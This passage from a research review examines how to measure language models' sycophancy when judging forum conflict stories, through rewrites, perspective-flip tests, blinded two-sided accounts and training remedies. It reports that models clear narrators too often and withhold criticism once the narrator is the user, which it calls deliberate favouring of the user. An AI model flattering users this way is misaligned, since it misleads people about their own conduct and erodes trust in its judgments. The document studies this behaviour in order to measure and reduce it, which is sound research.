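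Most of these changes were minor, such as a shift in tone or an awkwardly placed sentence. But agreement between the reviewers was so low that the audit can't show how often the program altered something relevant. If they spread the sample evenly over the eleven kinds of rewrite, it included only about 18 rewrites that changed the point of view, too few to estimate how many of the flips came from altered facts.

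The study also gives two conflicting flip rates for stories in which the models originally blamed no one, 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another. The 54.0% figure comes from a set that also gives 50.6% for "everyone at fault", 29.8% for the narrator and 8.9% for the other party. Since 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, these rates would produce an overall rate of at least 18%, but the reported rate for all rewrites is 12.4%. Neither figure for "no one at fault" is safe to use, though both suggest that such verdicts flip easily.

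### When an added sentence is evidence

The persuasion rewrites pose a different problem, because a model that changes its verdict after reading new information may be right to do so. Adding that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. The flip rate for the same rewrite was higher, at 11.6%, because many flips went the other way or came from chance.

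Whether the 4.3-point change is reasonable depends on how strongly other people's disapproval indicates that the narrator was wrong. Under Bayes' rule, a judge should multiply the odds that the narrator was wrong by how many times more likely the sentence is if the narrator was wrong than if the narrator was not. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the narrator was wrong. If relatives who saw the quarrel would criticize a guilty narrator 60% of the time and an innocent one 30% of the time, their criticism doubles the odds and raises the chance to 57%. If they only heard the narrator's account, they know no more than the judge does, and their opinion deserves less weight.

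Two of the other rewrites add new facts. A narrator who has overslept before had more reason to set a second alarm, and a sister who always expects others to pay may deserve less sympathy. These additions change the moral content, so a model that ignored them would make worse judgments.

The sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 1.9 points, though it adds no fact about the quarrel. Bayes' rule supports that change only if guilty narrators write the sentence more often than innocent ones do. The change could also be reasonable if the verdict covers the narrator's attitude as well as the act, since someone who sees nothing wrong with the act may well repeat it.

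The rewriting instructions make this result harder to interpret, because they required the program to remove statements that contradicted the new one. In one post, the program deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Some of the additional blame may therefore come from deleted expressions of remorse, which many judges would take into account.

One of the study's stories shows both effects. A man's girlfriend, who gets anxious after caffeine, asked him to make her an Earl Grey. He tried to nudge her into changing her mind, and she felt judged. He ended his post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models assigned no blame. When the program replaced that question with the claim that he had done nothing wrong, three models assigned the blame to him alone. DeepSeek's explanation was that he had "overstepped" instead of respecting her autonomy. He had done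 the same thing in the original, but there he at least seemed open to the idea that the choice was hers.

### Separating updating from deference

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, propose a way to tell reasonable updating from deference to the user. They ask a model how probable a claim is, such as that an action is moral, when nobody offers an opinion, when a named third party believes the claim, and when the user believes it. The change between the first two conditions shows how much an opinion shifts the model's estimate in general. They count any further change in the third condition as deference, because it comes from the opinion being the user's.

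The experiment covered moral judgments, judgments of cultural norms and forecasts of how conversations would end. With GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion had an effect equivalent to raising a probability from 50% to 58%, and attributing the opinion to the user added about two points. With Llama 3.2 3B, a third party's opinion had almost no effect, but attributing it to the user instead had an effect equivalent to a rise from 50% to 65%. A test that compared only the user's opinion with no opinion would have found substantial deference in both models.

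The method also checks whether a model's probabilities fit together. Let X be the claim that the action is moral and E a further piece of evidence about the case. The researchers ask the model for the probability of X, and for the probability of E if X is true and if it is false. They then calculate what the model should believe after learning E:

P(X | E) = P(E | X)P(X) / [P(E | X)P(X) + P(E | not X)(1 − P(X))]

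The model's error is the difference between this value and its stated answer. The formula is attractive for forum stories because it needs no correct moral verdict. But it tests only consistency, so a model that wrongly treats confident people as usually innocent could pass. It also leaves the user's opinion out of E, so a model that gives that opinion sensible weight will appear to make an error.

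A researcher could apply the three conditions to the airport story by comparing the original with versions that add "My flatmate thinks I did nothing wrong" or "I don't think I did anything wrong". Any extra leniency after the narrator's own claim would count as deference. The 1.9-point shift towards blame is hard to explain as deference, since it went against the narrator. One weakness is that a narrator and a flatmate differ in what they know and have at stake, so a sound judge could trust them to different degrees.

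Experiments on factual questions suggest that language models' treatment of sources has changed over time. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that seven small models accepted wrong answers more often after "I believe" than after "They believe", and that the user's claimed expertise made hardly any difference. More recent models do respond to credibility. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), four models sided with a reliable source more often than with the user when the two supported different wrong answers.

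However, Shapira and colleagues also found that models that resist users tend to resist good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Instructions not to defer to the user made models less likely to adopt suggestions from both the user and the credible source. If moral judgments work similarly, a value learner trained to discount narrators' self-defence might also discount a true excuse, such as the hospital visit.

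### Correcting for an imperfect rewriter

Language models make unrequested changes when they rewrite text, so comparing an original with its rewrite also measures the effect of those changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with reward models and film reviews. They tested whether starting with a vowel affects a review's score, which it should not, and added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel.

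One of these reviews started with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions makes the vowel appear to lower the score. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites had clean spelling, so comparing them gave the correct result that the vowel had no effect.

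The same correction would work for spin. Let y be a self-serving story and R(y) the blame it receives. Let plain() be a rewrite that removes spin and spin() a rewrite that adds it.

- Single rewrite: R(y) − R(plain(y))
- Double rewrite: R(spin(plain(y))) − R(plain(y))

Suppose every rewrite makes the narrator sound colder and adds five points of blame. In the worked example, judges blame the narrator for a serious act 50% of the time after a self-serving account and 80% after a plain one. A plain rewrite of the self-serving account would receive 85%, and making that rewrite self-serving again would give 55%. Comparing the original with the plain rewrite would suggest that spin reduces blame by 35 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 30. For a story that was plain to begin with, the researcher would compare spin(y) with plain(spin(y)).

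Reber and colleagues prove that the method is right on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effects of everything else. They call these assumptions sufficient and don't expect them to hold exactly.

The double rewrite can correct for some lost facts. If the first rewrite drops the hospital visit, the second cannot restore it, so neither version being compared contains the excuse. In the mitigation world, where wording has no effect, the effect of the missing excuse would appear as an effect of wording in the single comparison, but the double comparison would correctly show no effect.

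Invented facts are a more serious problem. A model asked to make the narrator look better may add an excuse, such as a long shift the day before, which a model asked for plain wording is less likely to do. Invented facts then vary with the direction of the rewrite, so the estimated effect of framing includes their effect too. Someone would have to read the pairs to catch this.

A double rewrite would also have improved the point-of-view experiment. Researchers could rewrite each post in the third person, rewrite that version back into the first person, and have the models judge both versions under the same neutral prompt. Both texts would have passed through the rewriting program, and neither would mention the forum.

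### Neutral versions for training and judging

The double rewrite corrects an average but does not produce clean stories for a value learner to read. A developer who wants those might instead ask a language model for a neutral version of each post. The benefit depends on when the developer does this. The table shows the predicted blame for a serious act described in self-serving wording in the spin world, assuming the neutral version keeps every stated fact and reads like a plain account.

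| Text used in training | Verdicts used in training | Text the learner judges | Predicted blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | From judges of the original | Original | 50% |
| Neutral | From judges of the original | Neutral | 59% |
| Original | From judges of the original | Neutral | 80% |
| Neutral | From new judges of the neutral text | Neutral | 80% |

As with masking, rewriting only the training stories helps little. It is better to train on the original posts, so that the learner learns how judges respond to plain accounts, and to rewrite a story only when the learner has to judge it. This needs no new verdicts. But a learner trained on human posts may react unpredictably to machine-written prose, and in that case the last option is safer.

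Neutral rewriting can also remove moral content. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), for example, prompted GPT-4o to shorten forum posts to at most 100 words, remove any sign of whether the narrator felt right or wrong, and turn conflicts with romantic partners into conflicts with friends. The researchers wanted stories that would not contradict the information the model already had about their participants. The prompt suits that purpose but would go too far as a remedy for spin. A typical post is several times longer than 100 words, the prompt removes remorse along with self-justification, and a person may owe a partner things that they don't owe a friend.

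A gentler instruction can still change a story. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked to improve a story while preserving its meaning, the models used fewer words such as "because" and "therefore" and fewer descriptions of what the narrator did or saw. They added abstract nouns such as "situation" and hindsight phrases such as "I now realize". The changes ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. When asked to preserve the author's voice, the models mostly kept the actions but still added hindsight and cut causal words.

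Each of these habits could affect a verdict. Shortening "I refused because she still owes me $300" to "I refused" removes the narrator's excuse. Adding "Looking back, I realize the situation was avoidable" suggests remorse, even if the narrator of the airport story never made such an admission. A rewrite could make both changes and still sound neutral.

Van Nuenen compared embeddings to check that the rewrites kept the stories' meaning, and found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, against 0.22 for random pairs. This shows that the rewrites stayed on topic, but it is weak evidence that they kept every relevant fact, since embeddings were a poor guide to moral similarity in the matching study. A developer could instead list the facts in each post, have a person compare the list with the neutral version, and restore whatever is missing. The result would still be limited to what the narrator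 chose to tell, though a retelling by the other party might add some of what was left out.

Models, not people, have judged the rewritten stories, and this is the main gap in the research. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that showed rewritten forum stories to human judges, though one may exist elsewhere. Isley and colleagues recruited 200 people, but they varied the replies to the posts and left the stories almost unchanged. Even when both the forum's top comment and a model had blamed the narrator, their participants considered the narrator not to be in the wrong 27% of the time. An experimenter therefore can't isolate the effect of a rewrite by comparing new judges' verdicts on it with the forum's old votes on the original, because the judges differ as well as the texts.

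The experimenter would need new judges, each randomly assigned to read one of the two versions. If they blamed the narrator about 30% of the time, roughly 1,800 independent judgments of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 4.3 percentage points. To account for the language model's style, the experimenter could give one group a plain rewrite and the other a self-serving rewrite of that plain rewrite.

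## Telling the same conflict from the other side

A rewritten post still tells the narrator's side of the conflict, even when it calls the narrator "the main person". A perspective flip retells the conflict with the other party as narrator. If a model clears the first narrator because the other party behaved badly, it should still blame the other party when that person is the narrator. A model that clears both may be favoring whoever tells the story.

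### How the flip test works

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used such flips to measure what they call social sycophancy, language models' tendency to protect the user's self-image too much. They sampled 2,000 forum posts with an NTA verdict. They then used GPT-4o to select the posts in which the other party was clearly in the wrong and rewrite them from that party's point of view, which left 1,591 pairs. Eleven models judged the posts one at a time and were told to answer only YTA or NTA. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it answered NTA to both posts.

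One pair concerns a couple who share their phone locations. The paper prints the openings of both posts.

| | Original post | Flipped post |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator | The boyfriend | The girlfriend |
| Question | Was he wrong to turn his location off? | Was she wrong to ask him to keep it on? |
| Her character | "a very jealous and insecure person" | "I've always struggled with jealousy and insecurity" |

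On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. Rates ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. The seven models with downloadable weights averaged 62%, compared with 23% for the four proprietary ones.

This figure is easy to confuse with the older 42% rate reported in *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper. That rate was how often eight models cleared narrators whom the forum had judged YTA, and it involved no flipped stories.

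The models also wrote free answers to the flipped pairs. GPT-4o labelled these answers as accepting both parties' framing, including their assumptions as well as their wording, in 76% of pairs. That figure is less reliable than the 48%, which needs no labelling. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) checked GPT-4o's labels on answers to other forum posts. Among the answers on which two human readers agreed, GPT-4o found accepted framing in 52%, and the readers found it in 30%.

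The printed pairs of original and flipped stories do not match the flipping prompt in the appendix. Under that prompt, GPT-4o should change "Am I the asshole" into "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?", so a verdict of NTA would clear someone other than the new narrator. But the new narrators in the printed pairs ask about their own conduct, so the researchers probably used a different prompt from the one they published.

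### Four models from 2026

Klem and Peters repeated the test in spring 2026 with newer models and 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs. They tested each model through the programming interface that developers and researchers use and through the chat website that most people use. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model cleared both parties.

| Model | Programming interface | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
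| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The study has 18,984 valid pairs of verdicts, but they cover only 1,000 conflicts, which each model judged several times. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain the gaps. In the chat interfaces, all three runs gave the same result for 91.4% of model-conflict combinations. Minimizing randomness in the API barely changed the rates for Gemini and Claude and raised DeepSeek's to 88.9%.

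Chat websites add their own instructions and other features, and Klem and Peters could not tell which mattered. They suggest that DeepSeek's lower rate in the chat interface may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because DeepSeek runs both routes to the model and only the chat interface had the lower rate.

If both routes lead to the same trained model, something added after training can roughly double or halve the rate. A flip score is then a poor guide to what a model learned from its training stories, and researchers can't assume that a score from their tests also holds in the chat window.

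### What a flipped story inherits

GPT-4o had only the first narrator's post to work from, so the second account isn't independent of the first. In the invented quarrel about the flat, the woman left out her brother's offer to pay rent. He would probably mention the offer first in a post of his own, but a flip of her post could not include it. In the flipped post, he would instead admit to living there for free and playing music while she slept.

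Something similar seems to have happened to the girlfriend in the location quarrel. In the flipped post, she introduces herself as jealous and insecure, which is how her boyfriend described her. A real girlfriend might have started with whatever made her suspicious. The flipped post also adds that she has been open about her jealousy, which makes her sound better.

Flipping a post can also remove the reason for blaming the new narrator. In another pair, a man had lost his temper with his mother-in-law because she screamed at his wife until his wife took their crying baby out of the car seat on the highway. In the flipped post, the mother-in-law asks whether she was wrong to yell at her son-in-law, who "refused to do anything" and got angry at her daughter for trying to soothe the child. The question no longer mentions the car seat or the screaming at the wife. Gemini still blamed the mother-in-law,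 but for yelling at him. The two verdicts would count as consistent even though the model had judged a different act.

Other changes make the new narrator look worse. In one original title, the narrator quotes their mother as saying "you know nothing" and explains that she meant her child was young and dumber than she was. In the flipped version, the mother says she told her child, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid." Unless the original post also contained those words, the rewrite presents the narrator's interpretation as something the mother admits saying.

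Inherited accusations should make models less likely to clear both parties, while lost facts and new excuses should make them more likely to do so. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, offers some evidence on which effect is larger. Wang found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. Restricting the test to faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial. If the faithful pairs were the other 48%, the rate must have been about 25 points higher among the pairs that had lost details.

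The audit was a five-week project for a course run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, so its figures need to be replicated. But the direction of its results makes sense, because if a flip drops the fact that made someone guilty, NTA is a reasonable verdict on what remains.

### When clearing both parties is consistent

Klem and Peters print a pair of posts for which a model answered NTA twice. In the original, a 15-year-old asks about getting mad at their mother for going to a sports bar without making dinner. In the flipped version, the mother asks about her "much-needed night with my coworkers". A sensible person could also answer NTA to both, because the child's anger and the mother's evening out are different acts and neither is obviously terrible. On the forum this would be NAH, but the test allows only YTA and NTA.

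Cheng and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by having GPT-4o check that the other party was clearly in the wrong. However, GPT-4o judged this from the first narrator's account. If self-serving wording or an omission misled it, a quarrel in which nobody behaved badly would enter the test as one with a clear wrongdoer.

ELEPHANT also assumes that people would endorse only one side, but the forum's records give some reason to doubt this. In the Scruples corpus, 63.3% of judgments cleared the narrator, counting both NTA and NAH. Suppose the other party to every quarrel also posted and was cleared equally often. The two rates would add up to 126.6%, so judges would have to clear both narrators in at least 26.6% of quarrels. This comparison is rough, because the other parties might be cleared less often and the ELEPHANT pairs are meant to have a clear wrongdoer. Still, people reading one-sided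 accounts would probably clear both narrators in some pairs. Showing each half of a pair to different people would supply the missing baseline.

A high score may also come from a tendency to clear everyone. A program that ignored the story and answered NTA at random 69% of the time would clear both parties in 48% of pairs, since 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.48. The score for double acquittals doesn't show how often a program blamed both parties, or how often it blamed only the first narrator, whom the forum had cleared. A researcher needs both rates to recognize a program that answers at random.

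### Collections in which both parties wrote

A real second account would solve the problem of inherited facts. Some collections include such accounts, but the disputes they cover are quite unlike those on the forum.

The KODIS corpus, used in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), contains dialogues between a buyer and a seller who quarrel over a jersey bought online for a sick nephew. Both sides write, and they disagree about what happened. But they are paid participants playing assigned roles, so they have no real conduct to excuse. They negotiate with each other over a refund, bad reviews and an apology, and no forum votes on who was wrong.

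Legal disputes are real conflicts with an outcome. *DRAssist* (2025) uses 104 car-insurance cases from India's national consumer commission, each with a clear winner, and 351 disputes over internet domain names in which the respondent formally submitted arguments. These documents mix both sides' arguments with statements of fact and legal analysis, so a researcher would have to separate out the parties' accounts. Winning also shows only that a party had the better legal case, since an insurer can be entitled to refuse a claim and still treat the customer badly.

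A value learner would need two people's own accounts of an everyday quarrel together with moral verdicts from outsiders, and neither source has this combination. Researchers could recruit pairs of flatmates or siblings and have each person write privately about the same dispute. Volunteers would probably have milder quarrels than forum posters, but a few hundred pairs would show how much a flipped post differs from what the other party actually writes.

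### Where the tilt comes from

Training on forum verdicts may explain some of models' leniency towards narrators, but it can't explain all of it, because models are lenient even where the forum was not. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts that the forum had judged YTA. On average, the models cleared the narrator in 51% of them, whereas a model that copied the forum's verdicts would have cleared hardly any.

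That result has its own weakness, because the forum had condemned every narrator in the sample. Any mistake by a model therefore counts as leniency, and a coin toss would have cleared 50% of the narrators. The forum may also contribute indirectly, because it usually sides with narrators. A model that has learned this tendency but can't follow a story may side with the narrator by default, and so clear many whom the forum condemned.

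A model might also be more easily misled by self-serving wording than the forum's judges are. Testing for this separately from siding with the user requires keeping the text the same and changing only the user's role in it. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 200 forum posts and seven models in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They first asked each model to comment on the narrator's actions, as if the narrator were someone other than the user. Then they sent the same post as the user's own message, with no added instruction. They used GPT-4.1 to label whether each answer implied that the narrator had acted wrongly.

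As outside evaluators, the models often blamed the narrator, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing so in 94% of posts and Llama 3.3 70B in 87.5%. When the narrator was the user, Claude withheld 27.7% of these critical judgments and Llama withheld 46.3%, with the other models in between. The models rarely blamed a user they had not blamed as outside evaluators, so Claude's overall rate of blame fell to 68% and Llama's to about 48%.

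The narrator's wording was identical in both conditions, so it can't explain this gap by itself. The models also hadn't simply missed the wrongdoing, since they had pointed it out as evaluators. Telling the models about the user's mood widened the gap, although this added no information about the quarrel. The average share of critical judgments that models withheld rose by 12.9 percentage points when the user had been feeling lonely and by 7.8 points when the user was joyful.

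The comparison probably overstates how far models side with users. Only the first condition explicitly asked for an evaluation, and an answer that offered sympathy without judgment counted as NTA, so some NTA answers never said the user had done right. The first condition also used the majority of five answers, while the second used a single answer. Isley and colleagues found no favouritism on average in newer models with their "Person A" test. Either the newer models have improved or much of the gap Li and colleagues found comes from the change of task.

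A smaller experiment also suggests that siding with the user is not the only problem. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, asked three models about ambiguous situations, such as a teacher who had become distant. The models adopted the narrator's interpretation in 36% of answers to first-person accounts and 19% of answers to third-person ones, though with 36 answers in each group, that difference could be chance. Only 9 of the 72 answers left the matter open. When the account was in the third person, the models more often replaced the narrator's interpretation with a different but equally confident one. A model that does this may give a firm verdict on a one-sided story even when the user is not part of it.

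### Preference data that reward affirmation

Developers adjust chat models using preference data, which show which of two answers a rater liked better. If raters like being agreed with, this training could teach a model to side with users regardless of how forum members judge the conflict. ELEPHANT tests this by comparing preferred and rejected answers in two sets of existing data. The first combines answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three sources, and the second is a sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless models.

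| Feature of the answer | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or views | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Is indirect | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The preferred answers were significantly more validating and more indirect, but by only 1 to 6 percentage points. Training can amplify a small preference, so this could still matter. However, the preferred answers were not significantly more likely to accept the user's framing, the feature closest to being misled by a slanted account. The comparison also doesn't measure whether raters preferred answers that cleared someone who was in the wrong.

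Experiments with users provide better evidence that agreement is rewarded. Cheng, Lee and their co-authors ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed their actions or did not. In both experiments, participants rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the affirming model more. Those who discussed their own conflict with it were also more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. If developers train on ratings like these, they will reward a model for taking the narrator's side.

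A lenient verdict on a forum story has two possible causes. A model may have learned from the forum that certain wording goes with innocence, or it may have learned from user ratings to be lenient toward the user. In ordinary tests the narrator is also the user, so both causes lead to NTA and the verdict alone cannot distinguish them. A plain classifier trained on Scruples is a useful comparison because it has no user. If it also cleared both parties in faithful flipped pairs, leniency toward the user could not explain its verdicts.

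### Both accounts, with the user hidden

An experiment in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, January 2026) isolates the preference for the user more cleanly than flipped posts do. It uses 60 disputes over matters such as inheritance, loans and dirty dishes. Each dispute has one list of facts and two accounts based on it, one from each party's point of view. The model always reads both accounts in full, labelled "my side" and "their side", and must answer "You" or "Them". Switching the labels changes which party is the user without changing the accounts.

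This design removes several of the earlier problems. Both versions of the test contain the same facts and the same spin, and a model can't be lenient toward both sides because it has to pick one.

Christian and Mazor measured the effect in log-odds. If a model chooses a party with probability p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), so even odds give 0 and a 99% chance gives about 4.6. Making a party the user raised the log-odds of siding with that party by an average of 9.34 for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen2.5 7B. Suppose GPT-4.1 would otherwise be evenly split on a dispute, and the labels shift its log-odds equally in each direction. With a total shift of 9.34, it would choose a party about 99% of the time when that party is the user and about 1% when the other party is. The effect varied across disputes, and GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them. Both models are old, so the effect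 may differ in size in current ones.

Once both accounts exist, it is simple to hide which party is the user. The researchers relabelled the accounts with random letters, as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". A model that reads only this version can't favour the user, because the labels don't show which party that is.

Christian and Mazor then gave the blind verdict to a copy of the model that knew which party was the user. GPT-4.1 followed the blind verdict 79% of the time, but more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). They call this intentional sycophancy. The gap is a measurable preference for the user, though it need not involve anything like a decision to flatter. A developer could avoid it by using the blind verdict directly.

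Hiding the user doesn't remove spin from the accounts. If one party writes "my alarm didn't wake me" and the other writes plainly, the better writer may still gain an advantage. But in real disputes, the second account could restore an omitted fact or contradict an excuse. The experiment can't show how much this would help, because the researchers based both accounts on the same facts. The order of the accounts may also matter, so the researchers averaged over both orders, as a developer would need to do.

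### Steering and prompting

When only one account exists, developers can try to change the model or its instructions, with mixed results. The percentages in the table are shares of flipped pairs in which a model cleared both parties. The last column lists what a scraped collection of posts and verdicts would not supply.

| Remedy | Result | What the scraped corpus lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Show both accounts and hide the user | No preference for the user is possible | The other party's account |
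| Tell the model not to favour the user | GPT-4.1's shift went from 9.34 towards the user to 5.94 against | Paired accounts to detect overcorrection |
| Put the post in the third person | GPT-4o: 40% to 35%; Llama 3.3 70B: 67% to 68% | Checked rewrites |
| Steer the model towards truthfulness | Llama 3.3 70B: 67% to 62% | Statements labelled true or false |
| Train on preferred answers, favouring responsibility | 23% | Answers ranked by that value |

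Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, but their effects are the least predictable. Christian and Mazor also told the models to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user significantly, though less than before, and Qwen's preference stayed very large under every instruction. In ELEPHANT, GPT-4o validated both parties in 69% of the flipped pairs, and this rose to 97% when it was told to be less validating where appropriate.

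The truthfulness method changes a model's internal activity while it writes, using directions associated with true answers. It had only a small effect here, perhaps because clearing a narrator rarely requires a false statement. The model can do so by stressing the narrator's good intentions.

Training on preferred answers looks more promising, but some of its results are misleading. Cheng and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B to be less validating, less indirect, less accepting of the user's framing, or all three. Three of the four versions cleared both parties in at most 10% of pairs, compared with 68% for the original model. But those three didn't answer YTA or NTA to most posts, and a pair counts as clearing both parties only if the model explicitly answers NTA to both posts, so a model can lower its score by not answering. The version trained only to be less indirect usually did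 answer, and it cleared both parties in 75% of pairs, so it apparently became more direct about telling people they were right.

The training data for these versions came partly from the forum. When the human answer to a post did not affirm the narrator, the researchers marked a model's non-affirming answer as the better one. This can teach a model to be as strict as the forum's judges, but those judges had also read only one side. A narrator whose wording persuaded them would still count as innocent in the new training data.
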